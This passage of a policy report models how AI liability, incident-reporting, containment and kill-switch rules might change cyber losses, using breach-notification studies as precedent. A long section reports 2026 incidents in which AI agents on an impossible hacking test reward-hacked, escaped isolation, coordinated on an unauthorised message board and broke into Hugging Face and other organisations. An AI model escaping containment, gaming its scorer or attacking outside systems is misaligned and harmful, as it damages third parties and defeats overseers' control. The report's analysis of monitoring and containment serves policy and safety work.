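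A good economic argument supports Tomé's position. Suppose a company could spend $10,000 on a repair that prevents $30,000 of expected losses. If it bears its own losses, it makes the repair. If an AI developer would compensate it for 80% of them, the repair saves the company only $6,000, and it may not make it. Courts can correct this by reducing damages for careless victims. A strict liability law for AI should keep that defence, because potential victims still control most of the measures that prevent intrusions.

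### Fewer attacks or a different payer

A liability law can make victims much better off while hardly changing the number of attacks. The next table shows this with invented figures. Developers compensate victims for 40% of their losses, and lawyers and courts cost a further 20% of the compensation. In the last column, developers also spend $20 million on precautions, which prevent 10% of the damage.

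| Millions of dollars a year | No liability | Compensation only | Compensation and prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Paid by developers to victims | 0 | 400 | 360 |
| Victims' remaining loss | 1,000 | 600 | 540 |
| Legal costs | 0 | 80 | 72 |
| Cost of precautions | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total cost to society | 1,000 | 1,080 | 992 |

Victims' losses fall by 46% in the last column, but the cost to society falls by less than 1%. With compensation alone, it rises by 8%. Someone who measured the law by victims' uncompensated losses would think it had worked brilliantly in both cases. A forecaster should use the first row to estimate the effect on attacks and the last row to judge whether the law is worth having. (Compensating victims may also be worth something for reasons of fairness, which the table leaves out.)

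Contracts can also shift the cost of damages from developers to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider's updated commercial terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms don't bind a stranger whose network an agent breaks into, but they may let the provider recover from the customer what it pays the victim. If a developer could recover 80% of any damages this way, the $50 million precaution would save it $20 million instead of $100 million. Customers would have more reason to supervise their agents, though most of them can't retrain a model or improve its refusals. Under Blackburn's draft, contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable.

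No published study measures how liability changes the number or cost of AI-enabled intrusions. Hawley's claim that developers would focus more on safety if they expected to be liable is plausible, but it is a prediction. OpenAI's slowdown in 2026 doesn't show whether he is right, because the company was also dealing with bad publicity, official investigations and difficulty controlling its agents. Comparing states with different laws wouldn't help much either, since a developer usually offers the same model with the same safeguards across the country. A better study would compare the precautions and losses of developers just above and just below the size threshold for compulsory insurance.

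Until then, forecasters have to guess how a liability law would affect losses. If the law covers misuse by criminals, a forecaster might assume 60% coverage, 5% effectiveness and 50% substitution, which avoids 1.5% of AI-driven losses. Raising effectiveness to 20% would increase the avoided share to 6%. If the law covers only agents that hack unasked, coverage might be 2% and effectiveness 30%, with no substitution because no criminal is choosing the tool. That avoids 0.6%. For 2027, the avoided share should be close to zero in every case, because Congress would have to pass a bill first and developers would then need time to change their models.

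## Intrusions by developers' own agents, and rules on containment and shutdown

Forecasts of AI-driven losses usually assume a criminal attacker. The loss identity begins with the number of attackers, and in each of the nine SaferAI models, the attackers are people with a budget and a target. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a forecast of criminal misuse would leave this loss out.

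### The breach of Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some got out of their isolated environment through a shared internal service.

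Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

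| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the test, but they decide it can continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts a new investigation |
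| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Attribution therefore took nine days from the first break-in. It might have taken much longer, because the agents' later attack on OpenAI triggered the 19 July alert. While investigating that alert, OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, according to the company's technical report. Hugging Face had also found traces of OpenAI's systems in its records, so it might eventually have identified the source. Without either clue, a forecaster could easily have counted the breach as a crime.

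OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which lists five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

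Neither that disclosure nor OpenAI's summary gives a dollar figure for the damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free, just to study the agents' records. A reasonable but rough guess for the total cost of a breach like this is $1 million.

### From a list of incidents to a yearly rate

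Several similar cases became public after July. *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on the four from May and June. In those four, the agents were gathering ordinary data rather than taking a hacking test. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) describes the Anthropic cases.

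| Date in 2026 | Developer | Organisation affected | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | At least three organisations | Malicious software ran on 15 systems |
| 25–26 May | OpenAI | University of New Mexico digital library | Attempt apparently failed |
| 28 May | OpenAI | Data USA, a public data service | Attempt apparently failed |
| 18 June | OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics service | Agents read health-spending totals and some non-public files |
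| 20–21 June | OpenAI | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | No private information taken, according to officials |
| 9–13 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face and a customer of the cloud company Modal | Stolen credentials, code and limited data |
| 20 September | OpenAI | An outside chatbot | None known |

The table is a minimum count of incidents. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) adds U.S. government websites to the places the agents accessed, though reading data from a website may not involve a break-in. Google and Meta have no rows, which could mean they had no incidents, failed to notice them or kept them private.

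Six organisations in the table suffered a successful break-in. Over the first 11 months of 2026, that is a rate of 6 × 12 ÷ 11, or about 6.5 a year. (Starting the clock in April and stopping it in September would give 12 a year, but choosing a period because it contains the incidents exaggerates the rate.)

The answer depends heavily on what counts as one event.

| What counts as one event | Events | Yearly rate |
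|---|---|---|
| A separate underlying cause | 3 | 3.3 |
| An organisation broken into | 6 | 6.5 |
| Any loss of control that California alleges | More than 80 | More than 87 |

The three causes are Anthropic's badly configured tests, OpenAI's data-gathering tasks and OpenAI's July hacking test. They may not be independent, because similar training could have led to both of OpenAI's problems. If they are independent, the 95% interval for their rate is roughly 0.7 to 9.6 a year, accounting only for chance.

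California's number comes from a lawsuit that its attorney general filed against OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents but told investigators about more than 80. The allegations are unproven, and many of the incidents may not have been break-ins. The rate in the table assumes that all of the incidents happened in 2026.

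Late disclosure makes recent months look safer than they were. Australia learned of the June intrusion about three months afterwards. A count made on 15 July would have included none of these cases, although most had already happened. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that, as of September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties and was still reviewing old activity. The count for 2026 will probably rise as past intrusions are disclosed, even if no more agents escape.

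Changes in testing also affect the rate. It helps to break it down:

**Incidents a year = risky runs × chance that agents go after an outside system × chance that containment fails**

Developers can change all three factors within months. They may run more tests on stronger models while improving containment, so last year's rate is a poor guide to next year's. The second factor isn't unique to OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it examined tried to cheat on its hacking tests, at rates of 8% to 14%, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a system other than its assigned target in about half of its cheating runs.

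During the main phase of the July attack, over 90% of the agents active on the message board quickly joined in. One containment failure thus led to a single campaign by hundreds of agents, so counting each agent as a separate chance of failure would be a mistake.

### Low costs so far

If 6.5 incidents a year each cost $1 million, the expected annual loss is $6.5 million. If each incident also had a 1% chance of causing another $1 billion of damage, that would add $65 million to the expected loss, ten times the original amount.

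Six low-cost incidents can't rule out a chance of disaster in each incident. The probability of six in a row without a disaster would be 94% if that chance were 1%, and still 26% if it were 20%. Both figures assume independent incidents, and shared causes make the evidence even weaker.

The damage at Hugging Face was small largely because the agents were looking only for information about a test. They got enough access to do much more. They changed a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, though nobody merged or released it. Many companies download software and models from Hugging Face, so a harmful change that reached users could have spread the damage widely.

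Criminals could also have used what the agents left behind. The security company HiddenLayer found that anyone online could have reached Hugging Face's internal configuration and credentials for several services. A forecast should allow for theft that follows such an accident.

Even including the 1% chance of disaster, the expected loss of $71.5 million is only about 0.014% of GovAI's $500 billion baseline. Forecasters of total cybercrime can nearly ignore accidents by developers' agents, unless a very costly accident is much more likely than this example assumes.

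### Required isolation and monitoring

A law that only required developers to isolate dangerous tests might have changed little in July, because OpenAI already described its test environment as isolated. The weakness was a shared service that could reach the internet and had previously unknown flaws. A useful rule would require several independent barriers and have outsiders try to break through them, including through any service that connects one test to another.

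Monitoring looks promising too. OpenAI has automated systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It now estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI made this estimate after using the incident to improve its monitoring methods, so it may be weak evidence of how well they would catch a different kind of failure.

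Someone also has to stop the test after an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, responders found the right test but let it continue. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours.

OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A mandatory version could make the pause automatic. False alarms would then interrupt harmless work, but that seems acceptable when a test involves hacking.

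Suppose better isolation prevents 60% of the 6.5 yearly incidents. Monitors catch 80% of the others in time, and responders stop 75% of those they catch. About one incident a year remains. If responders never stop anything, 2.6 remain, however good the monitors are. (These percentages are invented.)

Substitution should be close to zero, as with liability for agents that hack without being asked. The main gap would be in coverage, since an American rule wouldn't bind a foreign developer whose agents attack an American company.

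### What an independent investigation could add

Investigating an incident can help prevent a repeat. Hugging Face believed the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. If so, keeping solutions off public platforms would remove much of the motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. In that case, agents given impossible tasks might still attack outside systems to find information about the scorer, even if solutions were kept off those platforms.

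The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and the agreed scope left out most of what a regulator would want to know: how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would help. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators had the right to say whether it had removed anything important. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack.

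METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A law could require the developer to preserve records immediately and submit a short factual report within days, and require a longer study of causes before the developer resumes similar tests. It would also need to let investigators choose which records to examine.

OpenAI has since expanded outside access voluntarily. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, made partly to meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord. But Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material. These assessments may find problems before an accident, which is more useful than explaining one afterwards, but they don't give investigators a right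 to enter after a breach.

### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have reached the breach?

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their AI systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. Defying an order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day.

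The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything about the breach. But a press account on the same website, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the breach. The early date may explain why the bill fits the breach so badly.

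| Requirement in the bill | The July breach | Does the bill apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the system took more than $100 million of computing | The research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its cost is unknown | Probably |
| The company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | OpenAI sells other models but never offered this one | Unclear |
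| The incident happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" | The agents were taking a hacking test | Probably not |
| The system pursued a goal its developer didn't intend, or caused another listed kind of incident | The agents attacked outside companies | Yes, apart from the testing exclusion |

How the second requirement applies depends on the meaning of "technology". If it means a company's AI systems in general, OpenAI is covered. If it means one particular model, models used only inside the company are exempt, and models released this year are too, because they earned nothing last year. Congress surely doesn't want that result, but it should still fix the wording.

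The testing exclusion is harder to get around. It covers red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a controlled environment, and "other structured testing", which has no such condition. ExploitGym fits the second description well. One could argue that the test ended when the agents reached Hugging Face's real servers, which were not a controlled environment, but that condition applies only to red-teaming. The Secretary could update the definitions of covered companies and technology but not of an incident, so officials couldn't remove the exclusion by themselves.

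Even without it, a shutdown order would have come too late. The Secretary can act only after deciding that an incident has occurred, and a developer has 15 days to report one. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so its report would have been due on 4 August. By then it had stopped the test and, on 25 July, shut down the research model.

The bill might have had more effect in May. The agents first reached the internet during training, which is arguably not testing, and an OpenAI team saw some of this activity late that month. A report within 15 days could have led to an order about a month before the breach. But officials would have had to recognize a danger that OpenAI's responders missed on 27 June, when they let the test continue.

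Congress could make the exclusion end as soon as an agent reaches any system outside the test, cover models that developers use only internally, and require a report within hours. Even with these changes, an automatic stop by the developer would prevent more damage than a government order, because agents were active inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half days.

### What the pauses of 2026 imply

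After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

A pause directly prevents incidents only while it lasts. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so at 6.5 incidents a year, stopping all risky work for that long would avoid 0.25 incidents on average. If the developer does the same work later, the pause avoids none. Almost all of the benefit must therefore come from repairs made during the pause.

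The escape of 20 September happened after some of those repairs. The repairs may still have helped, because OpenAI reportedly noticed this escape within minutes, whereas in July it noticed nothing wrong until eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. But a forecaster shouldn't assume that a short pause restores containment.

OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer can stop valuable training despite what it calls significant costs and delays. The company was under intense public scrutiny, so its pause is weaker evidence of what other developers would do. As with testing laws, forecasters should count only the pauses that would not have happened without the law. They should also expect incidents to fall somewhat after a pause that follows an unusually bad month, even if the pause has no effect, because such months are rarely followed by equally bad ones.

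If a law required a pause after every detected escape, developers would have a reason to look less hard for escapes. Requiring monitoring and penalising concealment would reduce that problem. The law would also need a clear condition for restarting, such as confirmation by outside testers that the repairs work. A fixed pause of two weeks could end before the repairs are ready, or keep harmless work stopped long after they are finished.

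### Why release rules miss these accidents

A rule that applies at public release would not have affected the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol did have safeguards for public use, but OpenAI had reduced them for the test. When OpenAI later added ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Developers can't keep every safeguard on in every test, though, because they also need to know what a criminal could do after getting past them.

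Safeguards on public models also hindered the response. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, instead. Stricter release rules could increase the losses from such accidents unless they give investigators a quick way to get unrestricted access to models.

Rules that require more testing before release could also make accidents more frequent. If a law doubled the number of risky test runs and changed nothing else, the rate in the earlier example would rise from 6.5 to 13 incidents a year. Developers would have to halve the chance that containment fails to bring the rate back to 6.5.

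## What earlier security laws did to losses

AI rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on cyber losses, but researchers have studied one kind of older security law in detail. Breach-notification laws require companies to tell people about a breach of their personal data. California's took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every other state had one. Because the states acted in different years, researchers could compare identity theft in states that had a law with states that didn't yet.

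### Identity theft after breach-notification laws

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints that identity theft victims made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009. It compared the change in complaints in states that adopted a disclosure law with the change over the same period in states that had not. For example, if complaints rose from 100 to 110 in a state with a new law and from 100 to 117 elsewhere, the law's estimated effect would be a reduction of about 6%, from the expected 117 complaints to 110. The actual calculation covered 50 states over 16 half-years and controlled for income, unemployment, population, other fraud and laws on credit reports.

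The fall was 5.7% in a draft of the study, with a 95% interval from 1.7% to 9.8%, and 6.1% in the version Romanosky and colleagues published. The result is somewhat fragile. When the draft measured complaints per 100,000 people, the fall was 4.1% and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Data up to 2006 had shown no significant effect, according to a post by Romanosky that the blogger Dissent (2010) quoted in *Recommended*.

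The published study describes the 6.1% as a fall in identity theft caused by data breaches, but the complaints include identity theft of every kind. Company breaches account for up to 35% of the cases with a known cause. If the laws affected only those cases, they must have prevented about 17% of them (6.1 ÷ 35). In the formula for avoided losses, 35% is the coverage and 17% is the effectiveness after any substitution. In a survey that the draft cites, 12% of victims traced the theft to their dealings with a company and 56% didn't know the cause. On those figures, companies account for 27% of the cases with a known cause (12 ÷ 44), which implies an effectiveness of 22%.

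That is a large effect for notification letters to have, since many people don't act on them. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of 163,000 consumers used the free credit monitoring they were offered. In another study, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored their notification letters. Some people presumably did something simpler, such as cancelling a card. Even so, either companies also improved their security or the estimate is too high.

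Fear of losing customers is supposed to make companies improve their security. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined 302 stores of an American retailer that had disclosed a large breach, and found no evidence that revenue fell over 20 weeks around the disclosure. The study covers only one retailer, and a breach can be expensive in other ways. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach it disclosed in 2007, though its quarterly profits were up 47% a year later.

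### What longer data showed

The main challenge comes from *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023), which found a similar fall in identity theft using data from 2005 to 2010, but a smaller and statistically insignificant one when the data extended to 2019.

| Study | Period | Change in reported identity theft | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
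| Romanosky and colleagues, draft | 2002–2009 | −5.7% | −9.8% to −1.7% |
| Vaaler and Greenwood, short period | 2005–2010 | −5.1% | −8.9% to −1.1% |
| Vaaler and Greenwood, full period | 2005–2019 | −3.1% | −8.2% to +2.4% |

(The intervals for Vaaler and Greenwood follow from their standard errors.)

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The interval for the full period includes both zero and a 6% fall, so data from the longer period can't rule out the original estimate. The effect may also have faded as people got used to the letters. Romanosky and colleagues found a hint of this in their data. The fall was clear about a year after adoption but no longer significant six months later.

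Vaaler and Greenwood also counted the breaches themselves, using records from the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. They found no significant change in the number of breaches or of exposed records. They call these results "precisely estimated nulls", which seems too strong. The 95% interval for the number of breaches runs from a 24% fall to a 21% rise. For exposed records, they treat any estimated change smaller than a factor of 5.7 (1.74 on a logarithmic scale) as too small to matter, and that would include an 80% cut.

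As with AI incidents, the recorded number of breaches can rise just because a law makes companies disclose more of them. Vaaler and Greenwood repeated the analysis without the breach records that came from state attorneys general and got the same result. This only partly addresses the problem, because companies also have to tell their customers, and some of those notices reach the press.

Comparisons between states can understate or exaggerate a law's effect. A company must follow the law of the state where its customer lives, so a national retailer may adopt California's rules everywhere. States without a law then benefit too, which makes the effect look smaller than it is. Notices may also hide part of a fall in theft by prompting more victims to complain. But if thieves switch to victims in states without a law, complaints rise there and the effect looks larger than it is.

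### Which provisions seemed to matter

In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2023) applied a different method, synthetic control, to about twenty years of FTC data. For each state that adopted a provision, the method builds a weighted mix of states that hadn't, with the weights chosen to give the mix a similar history of identity theft. Any later gap between the state and the mix is the estimated effect.

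| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify people affected | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notifying consumers | −9.3% |
| Right of individuals to sue | −3.4% |
| Notice required if a thief takes encrypted data together with the key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches that the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

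Adding these estimates together could count the same effect twice, because a state may adopt several provisions at once. Kesari's summary of the results gives no standard errors, so a difference between 7.7% and 9.6% may be due to chance. The estimate for the basic duty is −5.6%, but Kesari writes that there is little evidence the duty had an effect.

The evidence on whether letting individuals sue reduces losses is weak. Vaaler and Greenwood estimate that laws allowing such lawsuits reduce identity theft by 3.5%, almost the same as Kesari's estimate, but their interval runs from a 13% fall to a 6% rise. Romanosky and colleagues found that stricter laws, which they defined partly by the right to sue, did no better than others.

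The increase in the last row is surprising, because one would expect more disclosure to help or do nothing. Kesari suggests that companies may have to investigate a breach before claiming the exemption, and that investigating improves their security. If so, a duty to report every minor AI incident could be less useful than a duty to investigate first. But the extra notices may simply have led more victims to complain.

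The effects are small in dollars. Kesari estimates that the basic duty saves about $102 million a year, assuming that each theft victim loses $1,300 and 200 hours of work, valued at $28 an hour. Lost time makes up four fifths of the saving. The total is about 0.02% of GovAI's $500 billion baseline. The true saving could be several times larger, because many victims never complain to the FTC.

### Encryption as a safe harbour

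Of these results, the one on encryption comes closest to evidence on a legal safe harbour. Most notification laws exempt encrypted data, so a company that encrypts its files can avoid the embarrassment of notifying people about a breach. Many of the laws leave it unclear whether the exemption still applies if a thief also takes the key. Some states resolved this by requiring notice in that case, and Kesari found 11.5% fewer reports of identity theft after they did.

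California's legislators expected such a change to make companies encrypt data properly, more than to make them send extra letters. Kesari's data cover only complaints, so they don't show how many companies changed their practices or what it cost.

According to Kesari, the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) found the opposite, that encryption rules were associated with more identity theft. It used data up to 2015 and an ordinary regression, which is less suited to separating the effect of a law from the reasons a state passed it. Kesari's method seems better, but forecasters shouldn't put much weight on the size of an effect when its sign depends on the method.

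The result suggests that a safe harbour for AI developers should depend on specific measures that companies can check. A company can tell whether it has encrypted its data and protected the key, but it is much harder to check whether it has "reasonable safeguards against hacking", the phrase in reports of the Hawley–Murphy bill. Kesari proposes exempting companies that adopt specific security standards, with regular updates, but the study doesn't test this proposal.

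### The forecast for the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for makers of software and connected devices, and requires stricter checks for critical products. The Commission expected the act to save the European economy €180 billion to €290 billion a year, according to Euractiv's *LEAK*, which described a draft shortly before the official proposal in September 2022.

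The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) assumes that cybercrime costs the world €5.5 trillion a year, a 2020 report's projection for 2021. That is eleven times GovAI's baseline, if we treat euros and dollars as equal. Measured against GovAI's baseline, the Act's predicted saving for Europe alone would be 36% to 58% of worldwide losses, which isn't believable. Scaling the predicted saving down in proportion to the baseline gives €16 billion to €26 billion a year.

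The assessment also assumes that 62% to 90% of incidents exploit flaws in hardware or software. The lower figure comes from preliminary results of a survey of companies that run essential services, and the higher one from a 2009 conference paper. Neither is a good estimate for all cybercrime in Europe, because much cybercrime is fraud, which often doesn't involve a software flaw.

The forecast looks optimistic. If Europe bore a sixth of worldwide losses (an invented share), its losses would be about €917 billion on the Commission's starting figure, and the predicted saving would be 20% to 32% of that.

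| Share of losses that involve a product flaw | Share of those losses the Act must prevent |
|---|---|
| 62% | 32% to 51% |
| 90% | 22% to 35% |

The studies of notification laws implied an effectiveness of 17% to 22% at best. A duty to make secure products acts more directly than a duty to notify customers, so it could have a larger effect. But organisations keep old devices for years, and attackers who can't use one flaw will look for another. A saving on this scale would therefore come slowly, if at all.

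The size of the saving also determines how much manufacturers could reasonably spend on compliance. Spending €100 billion would be worthwhile if the Act saved €180 billion a year, but far too much if it saved €16 billion. A careful comparison would include the cost of design, testing, paperwork and security updates, and the loss of any useful products that small companies stop selling in Europe.

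The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2022), which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, let the proposal go ahead but told officials to revise their draft. The €180 billion to €290 billion is a forecast the Commission made to support its proposed law, before any manufacturer had to comply, rather than a measured effect. Measuring the effect later will also be difficult, because manufacturers sell most digital products worldwide. A safer phone would also protect people outside the EU, leaving no good comparison group.

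### Which AI rules these precedents inform

Notification laws and product-security laws mostly make potential victims harder to attack. A consumer who freezes her credit report is better protected against every thief who tries to open an account in her name. A manufacturer that repairs a flaw stops attackers from using it, whichever AI model they have. Thieves can still look for other victims, but they can't undo these protections by changing tools.

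Unlike notification laws, many AI rules apply to the maker of a tool that attackers can replace, and they leave the victim's software as weak as before. We therefore can't infer what a release restriction would achieve from a 6% fall in identity theft after a notification law.

| Earlier rule | AI rule it can inform | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to people affected by a breach | Incident reporting | AI developers mostly report to officials, who would have to warn potential victims |
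| Right to sue | Liability | The suits could concern late notice of a breach, whereas AI bills concern the attack itself |
| Exemption for encrypted data | Safe harbour | Encryption is one well-understood measure, while AI safeguards keep changing |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Product testing, and early access that helps defenders repair flaws | The Act improves the product under attack, whereas an AI rule limits the attacker's tool |

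Incident reporting has the most useful precedent. If potential victims get a warning they can act on, a forecaster could assume an effectiveness of 0% to 20%. The upper end comes from dividing the 6.1% fall by the share of identity theft that starts with company breaches, and the lower end reflects the statistically insignificant result in the longer data. Most of the probability should go below 10%, because the original effect seems to have weakened and few people acted on their letters. The range already allows for thieves who found other victims in the same state, so the forecaster should make only a small further adjustment for substitution.

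If AI incident reports stay confidential and officials warn nobody, the effectiveness of reporting should be close to zero. Kesari found a 9.6% fall after states required notice to regulators, which is a reason not to set it at exactly zero. Officials may investigate companies or pass on warnings without publishing anything.

Reporting could improve later forecasts even if it prevented no attacks. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024), a study of the EU's privacy law, points out that notification duties let authorities compile statistics, and that American breach reports have led to many research papers. It also notes that authorities can share such data with researchers without publishing all of it, which would suit reports on AI misuse that contain sensitive details.

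The evidence on liability is consistent with the 5% effectiveness assumed earlier, but equally consistent with zero. The results of the encryption studies conflict too much to give a range for safe harbours. The Commission's forecast doesn't give a usable range for mandatory testing either, because it starts from a doubtful figure and uses no observed results. None of these precedents gives a number for release restrictions or for rules that keep a developer's own agents contained, so forecasters have to use expert judgment or explicit assumptions for both.

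The studies also count cases of identity theft, not their cost. Victims who learn of a breach quickly may lose less even if the number of thefts stays the same. Romanosky and colleagues cite a claim by the survey company Javelin that losses are 21% lower when consumers detect the theft within a week, though people who frequently check their accounts may differ in other ways. Data on identity theft gives no guidance about a worm that destroys data worldwide, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the 0% to 20% range to tail events.

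## The regimes compared in one worked forecast

Older security laws suggest a range for incident reporting but very little for other AI rules, so comparing the regimes requires assumed values. All the values below for coverage, effectiveness and substitution are illustrative, as are the savings calculated from them. The calculation still shows which assumptions the result depends on most.

The worked forecast starts from a world without safeguards, where AI causes $100 billion a year in losses. That is 20% on top of GovAI's $500 billion baseline, for a total of $600 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues left estimating the actual increase to later research, but they think more efficient versions of existing attacks could raise losses by 20%, even if AI gained no new kind of ability.

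### Nine assumed values

| Regime (all values invented) | Coverage | Effectiveness | Substitution | Share avoided | Avoided each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary rules | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | $9.6 billion |
| Mandatory evaluation tied to safeguards | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 16.8% | $16.8 billion |
| Liability | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 16% | $16 billion |

These savings look large next to the earlier examples, in which the September accord avoided 4.2% of AI-driven losses and a liability law 1.5%. Those examples counted only what the rule itself added. Here the savings under the voluntary regime also include the effect of the refusals, account checks and monitoring that developers already had. The effect of passing a law is therefore the difference between its row and the voluntary row, which is $7.2 billion a year for mandatory evaluation and $6.4 billion for liability.

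The table has no row for release restrictions because a developer can restrict a model's release under any of the three regimes. It also omits containment rules because the expected loss from accidents by developers' own agents was $71.5 million a year in the earlier example, less than 0.1% of $100 billion.

For voluntary rules, a coverage of 0.6 seems reasonable for attacks that need a very good model. It is probably too high for simple attacks, since the campaign against 1,200 websites appears to have run on a cheap DeepSeek model. No data supports the effectiveness of 0.4. SaferAI left safeguards out of its nine attack models because people could still get round them on frontier models, which suggested that determined attackers can reach most of a model's abilities. If so, 0.4 may be fair for amateurs but far too high for a ransomware gang.

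Mandatory evaluation gets slightly higher coverage because it also binds developers who would decline a voluntary audit. Its effectiveness of 0.6 is demanding, because a test would have to find 90% of dangerous models, somebody would have to act on 90% of those results, and the action would have to block about 75% of the losses. With the values from the earlier example of a testing law (30% effectiveness with the law and 20% without it), mandatory evaluation avoids $8.4 billion in losses and voluntary rules avoid $4.8 billion, which halves the gap between them.

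The values for liability are the hardest to defend. The argument for a coverage of 0.8 is that victims can sue any developer, but they may collect nothing from a foreign company or one with few assets. Studies of older laws also found little sign that a right to sue reduces losses. If liability instead had the same coverage as voluntary rules and raised effectiveness by only 5 percentage points, to 0.45, it would avoid $10.8 billion in losses, $1.2 billion more than voluntary rules. The $10.8 billion figure seems closer to the evidence than $16 billion, and the $0.8 billion difference between liability and mandatory evaluation in the table is not meaningful.

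Using the same substitution rate for every regime is doubtful too. A rule that covers more models leaves attackers fewer to switch to, so substitution might be lower under mandatory evaluation. But stricter refusals give more criminals a reason to set up an open-weight model, and they may keep using it. Mandatory evaluation would lose its advantage over voluntary rules if its substitution rate rose to 77%.

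### The assumption that matters most

With substitution at 0.2 instead of 0.6, mandatory evaluation avoids $33.6 billion a year in losses. Voluntary rules avoid $19.2 billion, which is more than mandatory evaluation avoids in the first table. Lowering substitution from 0.6 to 0.2 adds $16.8 billion to the saving from mandatory evaluation, while moving from voluntary to mandatory rules with substitution at 0.6 adds $7.2 billion.

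Substitution has this much influence because it leaves the most room for improvement. The saving from mandatory evaluation would rise to $24 billion with perfect coverage, $28 billion with perfect effectiveness, or $42 billion if no attackers switched tools.

| Input for mandatory evaluation | Range tried | Avoided each year |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.5 to 0.9 | $12.0 billion to $21.6 billion |
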